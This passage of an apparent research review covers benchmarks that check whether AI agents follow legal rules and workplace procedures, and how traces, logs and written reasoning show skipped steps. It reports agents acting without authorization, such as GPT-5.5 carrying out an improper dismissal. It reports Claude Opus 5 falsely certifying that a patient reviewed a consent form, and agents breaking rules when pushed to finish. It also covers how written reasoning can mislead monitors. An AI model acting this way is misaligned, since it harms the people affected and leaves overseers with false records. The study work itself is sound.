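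In the sentencing task, the model reads the facts of a US federal criminal case and calculates the offense level, a number that helps determine the recommended prison term. The researchers began with 833 court files from 2021 to 2025. A language model removed those with too little information, which left 250, and human reviewers approved 200. The average case lists 65 facts.

| | Diagnosis coding | Sentencing |
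|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| Rules | Guidelines (120 pages), index (1,304 pages) and code list (1,942 pages) | Federal criminal statutes and sentencing manuals for five years; the 2021 manual has 608 pages |
| Answer | Every applicable code, in any order | One offense level |
| Source of the answer key | Codes assigned by hospital coders | Sentencing memoranda, usually the prosecution's |

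### One sentencing calculation

One defendant in the test conspired to commit bank fraud, committed aggravated identity theft, and conspired to make or distribute marijuana. The fraud used credit cards under stolen and invented identities, and the proceeds funded a marijuana business.

The model first has to choose the manual for the right year and use its index of statutes to find the guideline for each offense. Identity theft stays outside the calculation because it carries a separate mandatory sentence. The other two offenses each get a subtotal:

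| | Bank fraud conspiracy | Marijuana conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 7 | 24 |
| Financial loss | +16 | |
| Number of victims | +2 | |
| Sophisticated methods | +2 | |
| Premises used for drugs | | +2 |
| Role in the offense | +3 | +3 |
| Subtotal | 30 | 29 |

The manual combines these subtotals by counting units rather than adding the levels together. The more serious offense counts as one unit, and an offense no more than four levels lower counts as another. Two units raise the higher subtotal by two levels, from 30 to 32. The defendant then gets a three-level reduction for accepting responsibility, so the final offense level is 29.

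A summary table elsewhere in the paper lists a base level of 20 for the fraud conspiracy. The calculation reaches 29 only with a base level of 7, so 20 appears to be a mistake.

### GPT-5's results

Soni and colleagues tested only GPT-5, in four set-ups:

- **Single retrieval.** A search tool finds relevant passages once, and the model answers from them.
- **Repeated retrieval.** The model can search again before answering.
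- **Manual browsing.** The model uses tools to open particular parts of the manual, such as an index entry or a guideline section. The researchers call this "ReAct-style tool use".
- **Staged workers.** The same browsing tools are available, but separate workers handle each stage and pass on short reports.

Exact match required every code on the list, or the precise offense level:

| | Single retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Manual browsing | Staged workers |
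|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: exact match | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Coding: precision | 52% | 59% | 58.9% | 59.9% |
| Coding: recall | 33% | 37% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Coding: main diagnosis right | 42.7% | 45.7% | 20% | 50.1% |
| Sentencing: exact match | 7.5% | 11% | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| Sentencing: average error in levels | 2.87 | 2.80 | 3.04 | 2.34 |

The precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5 listed about eight codes per case in the two retrieval set-ups and about six in the other two, compared with about 13 in the answer key. The retrieval prompts included an instruction to leave out a code rather than guess, which may have contributed to the shortfall. That instruction cannot be the only cause, because recall was even lower with the manual-browsing prompt, which included an instruction to check for missing diagnoses at the end.

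Manual browsing doubled the exact-match score on sentencing compared with single retrieval, but its average error was slightly larger because its wrong answers tended to be further off. Soni and colleagues point out that a difference of three levels can add tens of months to the recommended sentence.

They also read 50 failed runs from the manual-browsing set-up, 25 from each task, and classified each by the first visible mistake:

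| First visible mistake | Coding | Sentencing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global inconsistency, such as following the wrong family of codes or combining offenses incorrectly | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| Incomplete execution, such as stopping before checking every diagnosis | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Missing required element, such as a mandatory reduction | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The table counts each run only once, so it understates later mistakes. For example, a run that started in the wrong family of codes and also stopped too early would count only as inconsistent. Only three coding runs are listed as incomplete, yet this set-up found on average barely a quarter of the reference codes.

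### Whether the results support the conclusion

Soni and colleagues conclude that models struggle to carry out a long procedure consistently, even when they find the right information. The low scores are strong evidence that GPT-5 was unreliable in these set-ups, but the cause is less certain, for several reasons.

The paper defines success as reaching the right answer by a path that the manual allows, but its main score checks only the answer. In the example above, a model that overlooks the premises used for drugs calculates an offense level of 27 for the marijuana offense instead of 29. Because 27 is also within four levels of 30, the final offense level is still 29 and the model gets full credit. The researchers examined only failed runs, so nobody knows how many of the 31 correct answers in the manual-browsing set-up came from a valid calculation.

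A sound calculation can also be marked wrong because the answer keys come from sentencing memoranda, which are written by advocates. A prosecutor may argue for an increase that the defense disputes and the judge rejects. If the three-level increase for the defendant's role did not apply to the fraud offense, that offense's subtotal would be 27 and the final level would be 28. A model that reached 28 for this reason would be marked wrong, even if the judge agreed with it. The reviewers checked that the documents supported the proposed level, but other levels could also be defensible. Using the level the court adopted, or having two specialists calculate it separately, would give a better key.

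The reference codes depend on the hospital's coders, who also disagree. If a second coder had an independent 90% chance of agreeing with each of the first coder's choices and added no other codes, they would reproduce a list of 12 codes in only 0.9¹² = 28% of cases. Coders also normally work from the full record, so some of the reference codes may have no support in the summary that GPT-5 read. Soni and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement but do not measure it. They argue, reasonably, that it probably cannot explain recall of 37% or less. But the 1% exact-match score is hard to interpret without knowing how well another human coder would do with the same summary.

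Comparisons between the set-ups are also uncertain. With staged workers, 35 of the 200 sentencing cases ended without an answer because text from the statutes triggered the model provider's content filter. The paper does not make clear whether the reported score of 14.5% counts these cases as failures (29 correct out of 200) or leaves them out (24 correct out of 165). If it counts them as failures, the set-up got 17.6% of the answered cases right, which is higher than the 15.5% for manual browsing. The staged workers' average error of 2.34 levels presumably leaves out the unanswered cases, so it is not directly comparable with the other averages. The margin of error on a score of 15.5% from 200 cases is about 5 points either way.

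The experiment also does not separate finding a rule from applying it, and Soni and colleagues say they did not try to do so when they classified the failures. Giving the model exactly the sections each case needs, as one RuleTrek task does, would help to tell the two apart. If the score then improved greatly, it would mean that finding the rules was the main problem, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

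Finally, GPT-5 is no longer a good guide to what the best models can do. None of the set-ups had it turn the manual into a program, an approach that greatly improved GPT-6's results on tax returns. A program could easily apply the rules for combining offenses, but the model would still have to decide from the case file whether the fraud used sophisticated methods and what role the defendant played.

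## What tests on purchasing rules and workplace procedures show

No published test appears to check whether a model can carry out a government purchase under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) step by step, although purchasing is an obvious subject for such a test because officials have to take set steps and keep records of them. Existing studies measure whether models can review documents, find relevant sections or copy out clause numbers. The closest substitutes are tests on companies' internal procedures, which share some of the difficulties of regulations.

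### Tests on federal purchasing rules

Two papers from the Naval Postgraduate School's annual acquisition symposium come closest to measuring whether models follow purchasing rules step by step. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages*, Nangia and Wardwell (2025) had NIPR GPT, a Defense Department AI system, compare draft Navy documents with the official templates. The drafts included justifications, which explain why an agency wants to limit competition for a contract. The model's comments matched 4 of the 5 points in the human review of one justification, and 6 of 7 in another. They interpret the rise from 80% to 86% as a sign that the model had learned from the reviewers, but twelve points are too few to show that. They also do not report how many unfounded objections the model raised, so a model that objected to everything could have scored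 just as well. For the first justification, they list the same file name for the initial draft and the final corrected copy, so it is unclear which version the model reviewed. Nangia and Wardwell work for the Navy, but two of their co-authors work with Avum, which supplies purchasing technology to the military.

In the same study, the model searched contract records for missing clauses. The records omitted clauses that a contract includes by reference or in an attachment, so the model could not tell whether a clause missing from a record was also missing from the contract.

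The second paper, *Advancing Rule Development from NDAA Text* (Ramirez-Marquez and Gorman, 2026), is about writing rules rather than following them. Ramirez-Marquez and Gorman built a tool that reads the annual defense authorization act and lists the sections of the FAR and its defense supplement that may need to change. They define the tool's yearly score, which ranges from 61% to 87%, as the share of known matches it found. But every score in their table is actually the share of the act's sections for which the tool found at least half of the known matches. In 2015, for example, the tool found fewer than half for 7 of 18 sections, and the score is 11/18 = 61%. The share of all known matches found could be higher or lower.

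Raihan, who co-founded a company that sells software for writing federal proposals, describes a smaller test in *I built the first open benchmark for federal contracting AI*. One task is to copy clause numbers from purchasing documents. On text from the real regulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented none of the 182 numbers it listed, while GPT-4o invented 11% of its numbers and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 32%. Another task is to identify the type of set-aside from a public notice. This doesn't test whether a model can apply the Rule of Two, because the officer has already made that decision by the time the notice appears.

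These skills would be useful in a real purchase, but a model could have them all and still decide on a set-aside without researching the market.

### How the tests on company procedures work

Companies call their written procedures standard operating procedures, or SOPs. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 kinds of work for which staff at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, already used language models. These include taking restaurant bookings and analyzing complaints. Each of the 397 cases is a single prompt containing the model's role, the procedure, the input (usually a conversation) and the required output format. The model has no tools.

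Thirteen of the 23 procedures are wide, with few levels but an average of 58 possible endpoints. The other ten are deep, with long chains of conditions. When the model has to write a reply to a customer, it must also give the number of the matching reply in the procedure. A program then compares that number with the answer key, which avoids the need for a model judge but doesn't check how the model reached that endpoint. In the version published in July 2026, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also count 3,422 subtasks, or about nine per case.

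In *SOP-Bench*, by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, an agent follows one of 13 procedures, such as registering a patient, inspecting an aircraft or verifying a business. It receives the procedure, the data for one case and a set of tools. The tools return stored results, so every agent gets the same response to the same call. A program compares the final output with the answer key. The software also records each tool call, but Nandi and colleagues leave scores for planning and tool use to future work.

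The later version of the paper describes the procedures as the work of human experts. In the first version, however, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) described a process in which a language model wrote the procedures from short descriptions and experts checked them. Ten of the 13 procedures have the same names, lengths and numbers of tasks in both versions, so it is unclear how much of the text experts wrote.

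*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that is closer to an office job. Each of the 65 tasks places an agent in a fictional company with files and, in most cases, email and chat. The agent gets a short request, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, and has to open and read a handbook of 20 to 124 pages to find the rules. Experts wrote ten handbooks based on real company policies. Other experts then changed details for each task, such as an approval limit or the person who can authorize a dismissal, so that remembering another version does not help.

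Programs check the final state of the company's files and accounts against 824 criteria, about 13 per task. About 28% of the criteria concern things the agent must not do. In one task, the agent must schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events. The calendar must end with exactly 286 events, and the mailbox must still contain its original seven messages. An agent that booked the right interviews but also sent an unrequested email would therefore fail, while one that skipped a required look-up but guessed the result correctly would still pass.

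### Current scores

| | SOP-Maze | SOP-Bench | HANDBOOK.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Meituan | Amazon | Surge AI |
| Cases | 397 | 2,411 | 65 |
| Average length of the rules, in tokens (word fragments) | 5,040 | 1,394 | 22,300 |
| Tools | None | 3 to 26 | 82 |
| What a program checks | Chosen answer | Final output | End state, including forbidden changes |
| Best result | 33% of cases fully right | 72.4% | 52.3% |

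The results in the last row are not comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and were run on models of different ages. Only the HANDBOOK.md figure includes recent models.

In June 2026, no model met every HANDBOOK.md criterion in more than 25% of runs. In July, Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2%. The HANDBOOK.md leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page now shows Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 52.3%. The test has only 65 tasks, so the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, too wide to reliably separate these three from the sixth-place model, at 47.1%.

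Panavas and colleagues also calculated a score that allows one missed criterion per run. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, but GPT-5.5's only from 21.5% to about 32%. If a model had the same independent chance of meeting each of 13 criteria and met all of them in 22% of runs, it would miss at most one criterion in about 57% of runs. Both models scored lower than this, GPT-5.5 much lower, so their errors tended to occur together. One unauthorized dismissal, for example, can violate several criteria at once. The researchers warn against relying on the lenient score because the one missed criterion is often an approval or a requirement to stop.

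In SOP-Maze, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 points. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 46 out of 100 but got only 132 of the 397 cases right. The published counts for this model add up to 407, probably because of a misprint. The paper lists 268 wrong but well-formatted answers, but 258 would fit both the total and the score.

On one SOP-Maze procedure, for rating customer service, all 18 models scored 18 or 20 out of 100, about what a model would get for well-formatted answers that were all wrong. The procedure may be very hard, but such a uniform result is also a reason to check the answer key. Wang and colleagues chose inputs that reflected problems staff had with the models, so the scores probably understate how well the models did in everyday use.

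SOP-Bench scores varied widely between procedures, which the average does not show. The best score for each procedure ranged from 58% for verifying a business to 100% for registering a patient. Scores also depended on the software around the model. On aircraft inspections, Claude 4 Opus scored 45% when it simply called tools and 97% when it alternated between written reasoning and tool calls. Newer models did not always do better. With the second method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63.3%, while the older Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 68.7%. An office that changes either its model or its software would therefore need to repeat the test.

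All three companies that made these tests have a commercial interest in the subject. Surge AI sells data and training environments to AI developers, and its post about HANDBOOK.md invites readers to get in touch about building similar environments, so low scores may help it find customers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its Claude models, which make up eight of the 11 models in Amazon's test. Meituan develops its own language models but included none of them in its test. All three companies have released their tasks, so outsiders can check much of this work.

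### How the models fail

Some of the most serious failures in HANDBOOK.md involved acting without proper authorization. One handbook allowed an involuntary dismissal only with written authorization from one of two named people. A vice president who was not one of the two ordered a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined, cutting off the employee's access and announcing the departure to coworkers. In one run it searched for the authorization, found none and went ahead anyway.

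In another task, the agent had to confirm that a manager had approved a $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. It then misidentified the analyst as the finance controller and cleared the expense. In a third task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a treatment approval request that relied on a lab result one day too old, without opening the file.

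The end state shows that both agents broke the rules, but only the trace shows that Claude Opus 4.8 made the required check and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not. The two failures also need different remedies. Software that refuses to submit a request until the agent has opened the lab file would have forced Gemini to look. A similar rule for the expense would not have helped Claude, which had already found the approval and misread it. Panavas and colleagues do not report how often each kind of failure occurred, and newer models have since replaced the ones in these examples.

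Wang and colleagues found that 177 of the wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking had a mistake in following the procedure, 166 had a misunderstanding of the conversation and 60 had a calculation error. Some answers had more than one of these. A typical procedural mistake was to assume that a condition was met and move on to the next step. Models also applied a general rule when the procedure gave priority to a more specific one. In the conversations, they missed changes of mind, such as when a customer threatened to complain but later decided to let the matter go.

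In SOP-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer video-labelling tasks when it was given irrelevant tools. The labelling procedure needs six tools, and the model completed 37% of the tasks when it had only those six. When Nandi and colleagues added 20 others, it completed 20.8%.

The number of steps was a poor guide to difficulty. Models averaged 84% on a fraud-detection procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points, but only 28% on the video procedure, which has 8 steps and 2 decision points. The two procedures also differ in subject and number of tools, so this comparison does not rule out that length makes a procedure harder.

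### Testing a model against any rulebook

Writing cases for every regulation by hand would be slow. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, describe a system that takes any rulebook and produces the test itself:

1. The system extracts each obligation along with its original wording.
2. Three models vote on whether an AI assistant could obey or break the obligation in a single response or tool call.
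3. For each obligation that passes, the system creates four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule.
4. A model judge grades the responses.

Rhodes and Singer of Confidential Core AI applied this to 11 documents containing 1,003 obligations. The documents included rules on financial firms' conduct, laws on AI transparency, and the guidelines that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. Of the obligations in the companies' guidelines, 68% passed the vote, compared with only 25.4% of those in the conduct rules. Most of the conduct rules bind a firm, a committee or a record-keeping system, so a single response from a model can neither satisfy nor break them.

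Even the 25.4% may be too high. In a small blind check, an expert agreed with about two-thirds of the conduct rules that the vote had accepted. If that proportion holds generally, only about 17% of these rules suit this kind of test.

Of the extracted obligations that the expert checked, 94.6% were faithful to the text, but the extraction step tended to drop qualifications. These omissions can make a model look worse than it is. For example, if the system shortened the Rule of Two to "set contracts aside for small businesses", it would mark a model's justified refusal to set a contract aside as a violation.

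Compliance scores also depend on which model grades the responses. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models regrade stored responses, one tested model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. A buyer could therefore use such a test to compare models, but should not rely on the exact score.

The counting method can make a similar difference. GPT-4o, an old model, broke 70.7% of the strict rules in OpenAI's guidelines if one bad response out of four counts as breaking a rule, but 36.2% if each response counts separately. A claim that a model complies with 80% of a regulation would mean little unless the tester also reported the judge, the counting method and the share of the rules the test covered. BMMS tests each rule separately, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can follow several steps in the right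 order.

### Whether company procedures can stand in for regulations

Much of the work in a federal purchase resembles the tasks in HANDBOOK.md. The agent has to compare an amount with a limit, find out who can approve the purchase, stop if an approval is missing and leave a record. An agent that dismisses an employee on the wrong person's orders could make the same mistake with a contract. Company procedures also have exceptions, and some tests require the agent to use many tools.

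Company handbooks differ from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) mainly in where the rules come from and how they change. A handbook is usually the highest authority an employee has to consult, and its author can change it informally. In the exit-interview task, the agent's instructions are to follow the author's email if it conflicts with the handbook. A contracting officer cannot treat an email from a drafter of the FAR as an amendment. The officer has to know which official version the agency has adopted, when it took effect and whether a statute overrides it. Two HANDBOOK.md tasks include an outdated copy of the handbook, but choosing the newer of two files is much easier than working out which legal text applies. A handbook also usually contains its own definitions, whereas the FAR's meaning of "small" depends on another agency's size limits.

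The company tests also leave little room for judgement. Wang and colleagues kept a case only if at least three annotators agreed on a single answer. Nandi and colleagues had experts check that the logic of every case was unambiguous. These are sensible ways to get a reliable answer key, but they exclude the kind of judgement that the Rule of Two requires. A model could do very well on such tests without having to recognize that a rule leaves a decision to someone else.

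A model may also have been trained on a current or outdated version of the FAR, whereas the altered handbooks in HANDBOOK.md are meant to be new to it.

A low score on company procedures is a better guide to a model's work with regulations than a high one. An agent that ignores approval limits in a 37-page handbook, the median length in HANDBOOK.md, should not handle purchases without close supervision. Even if an agent followed the handbook perfectly, an agency would still need to test whether it could find the right version of the FAR, apply the legal definitions and leave the officer's decisions to the officer. A low score is still not conclusive, because a routine purchase may involve fewer obligations than a typical HANDBOOK.md task.

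Much of the method could be reused in a direct test. A tester could give an agent the FAR, an agency's own rules, a purchase request and a mailbox, and have programs check the end state for forbidden actions as well as required ones. Paying purchasing experts to handle questions of judgement would probably be the most expensive part.

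## Checking the steps from the record of what the model did

A program that checks only the end state, as in HANDBOOK.md, usually can't detect a skipped look-up. A tester has to examine the record of the run to find one, and some parts of that record are much weaker evidence than they seem.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

In the earlier example of the $16,000 microscope purchase, the contracting officer has to find out which small firms could supply them before deciding whether to set the contract aside for small businesses. Suppose an agent prepares the purchase and can search a supplier database.

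| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The agent recommends a set-aside | Whether it did any research |
| Written reasoning | The agent wrote that three small firms could bid | Whether that thought led to the recommendation |
| Filled-in fields | The form gives the number of small firms as three | Where the number came from |
| Tool-call log | The agent searched the database before deciding, and got three results | Whether it used the results |
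| Changes in the purchasing system | The solicitation contains the set-aside notice | Whether any check came first |

The tool-call log is the part of the trace that the software writes, so the model cannot invent an entry. The log is especially useful for showing that a step did not happen. If the database is the only source of supplier information and the log contains no search, the agent did no research. We cannot conclude this if the agent could also have found the information through an unlogged tool.

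A missing log entry is stronger evidence that a model skipped a step than an entry is that the model followed it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 open-weight models in simulated organizations and gave them 97 kinds of task that they could finish only by breaking a rule. For example, a finance document requires two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The agents broke such rules in 43.6% of runs when instructions and automatic reminders pressed them to finish. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. A model judge examined 98 of the violations and found that the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning in 87 of them. A checker that gave credit for opening the document would have passed nearly all of the runs with violations.

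Reading the rule may still help a little. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who help people obtain care. Agents that had opened the guide to getting a patient's consent acted without a required permission in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that had not.

A form can look complete even when the model skipped a step that the form certifies. In one of these cases, a consent form has a box certifying that the patient has reviewed when the authorization ends and how to revoke it. Claude Opus 5 ticked the box without asking the patient. Sixteen runs of this case achieved everything the patient needed, and all 16 included the same false entry.

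*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a program that checks whether every file name, identifier and number in an agent's answer appeared in an earlier tool result. If an agent cites the $15,000 micro-purchase threshold and no tool result contains that figure, the agent probably recalled it from training. But finding the figure in a tool result doesn't prove that the agent relied on it.

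### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it often reads like an account of how they reached the result. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words do not describe that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that a human reader would not notice.

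This evidence has become less reliable with some recent models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but found its reasoning still legible and informative.

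Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by corrupting one of them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct worked answers from small models, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B followed the changed step to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On harder reasoning tasks, it did so 40.9% of the time. The written step therefore did not determine the answer in most of the mathematics problems. If larger models behave the same way, their written reasoning will be least informative about the steps they find easy, which in a regulation may include most of the routine checks.

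*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. In the study, 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted what each of the 18 would answer if one or two facts about the patient changed. The predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanations, so the explanations contain information about how the models answer.

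However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A tester can therefore use written reasoning to decide where to look for a fault, but should not accept it as proof that the model carried out a required step.

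### ContractEval step by step

ContractEval, which defines procedural failures in terms of active obligations, compares what the procedure requires with what the record shows. Singh and colleagues divide the work into five stages:

1. **Compile the procedure.** The system turns the written text into a graph. Each point is an obligation, with the passage that requires it, and each arrow shows that one obligation has to come before another. Constraints that apply throughout, such as protecting privacy, go on a separate list.
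2. **Keep the active part.** Given the facts of the case, the system keeps the obligations that apply and whatever must precede them. It drops the other branches.
3. **Extract what the model did.** A language model reads the response or trace and builds a second graph of the actions it finds. It does not see the list of expected obligations, and the system discards any action without supporting text in the record.
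4. **Match the two graphs.** The system pairs obligations with actions, using the words they share, and rejects weak pairs.
5. **Score the differences.** An obligation without an action is a missing step, and an action without an obligation is an extra one. Order, choice of branch, general constraints and output format each have their own score.

These are the two main formulas, with a third for extra actions:

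obligation recall = required obligations with a matching action / all required obligations

order conformance = required orderings that the record satisfies / all required orderings

precision = actions that match an obligation / all actions found

An ordering counts as satisfied only if the record contains both steps in the right order.

The $16,000 purchase has six active obligations under the set-aside rule: compare the value with the threshold, check for exceptions, research the market, judge whether two small firms are likely to make competitive offers, decide, and put the notice in the solicitation. A reasonable graph has five orderings. The value check, the exceptions check and the judgement each come before the decision, the research comes before the judgement, and the decision comes before the notice.

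Suppose an agent skips the research, assumes that enough small firms will bid, and sets the contract aside for them. Three capable firms do exist, so the outcome is correct. The first row below gives this agent's scores, and the other two rows show different faults.

| Run | Obligation recall | Order conformance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the research | 5/6 = 83% | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |
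| Does the research after issuing the solicitation | 6/6 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Does everything in order, plus one unneeded search | 6/6 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 6/7 = 86% |

The pattern of scores shows the kind of fault but not how serious it is. An agent that did the research but forgot the notice would also score 83%, 80% and 100%. The unneeded search in the third row may be harmless, so low precision counts as a violation only if the rules forbid the extra action.

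### How well model judges and ContractEval find planted faults

To test the method, Singh and colleagues wrote graphs for 10 procedures, on subjects such as aircraft inspection and patient intake, and prepared 20 correct runs of each. They then made six faulty copies of every run, each with a different error: an omitted step, a wrong branch, two swapped steps, an added action, a broken constraint and a broken output format. That gave 200 correct runs and 1,200 faulty ones.

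Four models served as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B. The same four also took turns extracting the actions for ContractEval.

| Method | Right verdict (all 1,400 runs) | Faulty runs missed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges, output only (average) | 49.5% | 58.4% | 2.6% |
| Model judges, with the trace (average) | 57.0% | 49.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the trace | 75.1% | 29.0% | 0% |
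| ContractEval, hand-checked graphs | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ContractEval, GPT-4o extracts the actions | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ContractEval, GPT-5.4 extracts the actions | 98.2% | 0% | 12.5% |
| ContractEval, Qwen2.5-7B extracts the actions | 94.4% | 0% | 39.5% |

The first column is easy to misread because six of every seven runs are faulty. A judge that flagged every run would be right 86% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4. The other two columns are more informative.

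Almost all the faulty runs that GPT-5.4 passed had an omitted step or swapped steps, the faults that a test of procedural fidelity most needs to find. It passed 150 of the 200 runs with an omitted step and 186 of the 200 with swapped steps, but only 12 of the other 800 faulty runs. In a separate trial, the researchers gave it the graph of required steps, and it still passed 157 and 185, respectively, so a lack of information about the procedure does not explain these misses.

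ContractEval's perfect score with hand-checked graphs shows that the scores respond to each fault as they should. It does not show that software can find faults in ordinary runs, because both graphs were correct from the start, so a planted omission was already visible as a missing point.

The rows with automatic extraction come closer to practical use, although the graph of required steps was still checked by hand. No faulty run went undetected, but the number of false alarms depended heavily on which model did the extraction. The four versions identified the right type of fault in 66% to 92% of cases.

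The models did poorly at compiling the procedure into a graph, recovering only 17% to 55% of the steps and 2% to 31% of the orderings in the hand-checked graphs. Some of the gap may arise because the models divided the same text into larger or smaller steps than the hand-checked graphs did. The models were much better at picking out the steps that apply to a given case, choosing exactly the right set in 87% to 91% of cases. For a regulation that governs thousands of cases, it therefore makes sense to pay experts to write the graph once, then automate the later stages.

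The experiment provides little evidence about branching, which is much of what makes regulations hard. Eight of the 10 procedures have no branch points, so it is unclear what the wrong-branch copies of those procedures got wrong. Each faulty run also has exactly one fault, whereas a real run may have several that hide one another.

### Conformance checking in business processes

Companies were comparing records with procedures long before they had agents, a practice known in process mining as conformance checking. Its inputs are an event log, which records the steps of each real case, and a process model, which describes the permitted steps (*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, 2025). The output is a list of deviations and a "fitness" score for how well each case conforms. Organizations also use these techniques to monitor regulatory compliance, the subject of *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory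 Compliance Monitoring* (2025).

The leading technique, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), is alignment, which matches the log with a run that the process model permits. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) names the two kinds of mismatch. A "model move" is a step in the process model that is missing from the log, and a "log move" is an action in the log that the process model does not allow at that point. Each mismatch carries a penalty.

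In the microscope purchase, skipping the research produces one mismatch, a model move. Doing the research after issuing the solicitation produces two: a model move where the research should have been and a log move where it took place. If each mismatch adds 1 to the penalty, late research scores worse than none. ContractEval is more lenient with the same run, giving full credit for recall and deducting only for order. Neither approach suits every rule, because late research cannot inform a decision already made, while a late filing may still be useful.

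Process mining normally starts with a formal model that someone has written and a log that names each business step. A regulation is prose, and an agent's log contains entries such as a database query, which someone has to recognize as market research. ContractEval uses language models to bridge that gap. Elkoussy and Perez avoid it by having the tester write rules directly about tool calls, for example that a supplier search must come before the set-aside decision. Their score is

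compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules).

A program applies the rules, so the same trace always gets the same score. The program can also check each call before it runs and block any that would break a rule. Blocking a call once, with a warning, improved compliance for five of the seven models tested. Blocking can't enforce a rule that something must happen eventually, because the program can't tell whether the rule has been broken until the run ends.

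### How often successful runs break the rules

BABA-Bench gives one of the clearest recent estimates because a program checks every action as the agent takes it. An action fails if the agent lacks a required permission, uses a fact it has not confirmed, or does something the case prohibits. Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each of the 47 cases. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. The share was 11% for the easiest group of cases and 45% for the hardest.

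Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke rules in 36% of those successful runs. Only 52.5% of its runs both reached the outcomes and followed the rules. GPT-5.6 Terra reached the outcomes in 53.9% of its runs and broke rules in 14% of those.

When the same model handled the same case both properly and improperly, the improper run took six more steps on average, so the agents were not saving effort. The researchers also gave two models a list of steps already verified as safe. With this list, the share of runs that reached the outcomes without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. These models could carry out the procedure once someone had worked out the steps, which is encouraging for regulations that already list them.

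Violation rates vary widely between tests. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found a violation in 10 of 189 successful runs (5%) on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, when nothing blocked forbidden actions. The benchmark grades the final database, so a forbidden change often makes the run fail, which excludes it from this count. On AgentDojo, another test, 71 of 570 successful runs (12%) contained a violation. Cao and colleagues reported much higher rates, from 27% to 78%, because they used a model judge with a broader definition of a violation.

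Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes flagged by that judge and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags, depending on the model. They did not check the runs it had passed for missed violations. In the ContractEval experiment, the judges also flagged few clean runs, but they missed many faulty ones. These results suggest that a violation reported by a good model judge is usually real, but that a clean verdict is weak evidence of compliance.

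A checker that looks only for forbidden actions has a similar weakness, because an agent that does nothing breaks few prohibitions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes 2,640 runs of tasks with at least one prohibition. The agent broke no prohibition in 91.2% of these runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failed runs, it broke no prohibition but missed another requirement.

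### Allowing for valid alternative routes

A count of violations is fair only if the agent could have completed the task without any, and if the checker accepts every legitimate way to do that. ContractEval can accept a substitute, such as reviewing last month's bids instead of doing new market research, if the tester lists the two as equivalent. Otherwise the substitution may count against the agent twice, as a missing step and as an extra one. Matching steps by shared words makes this more likely, since "reviewed last month's bids" shares no words with "research the market".

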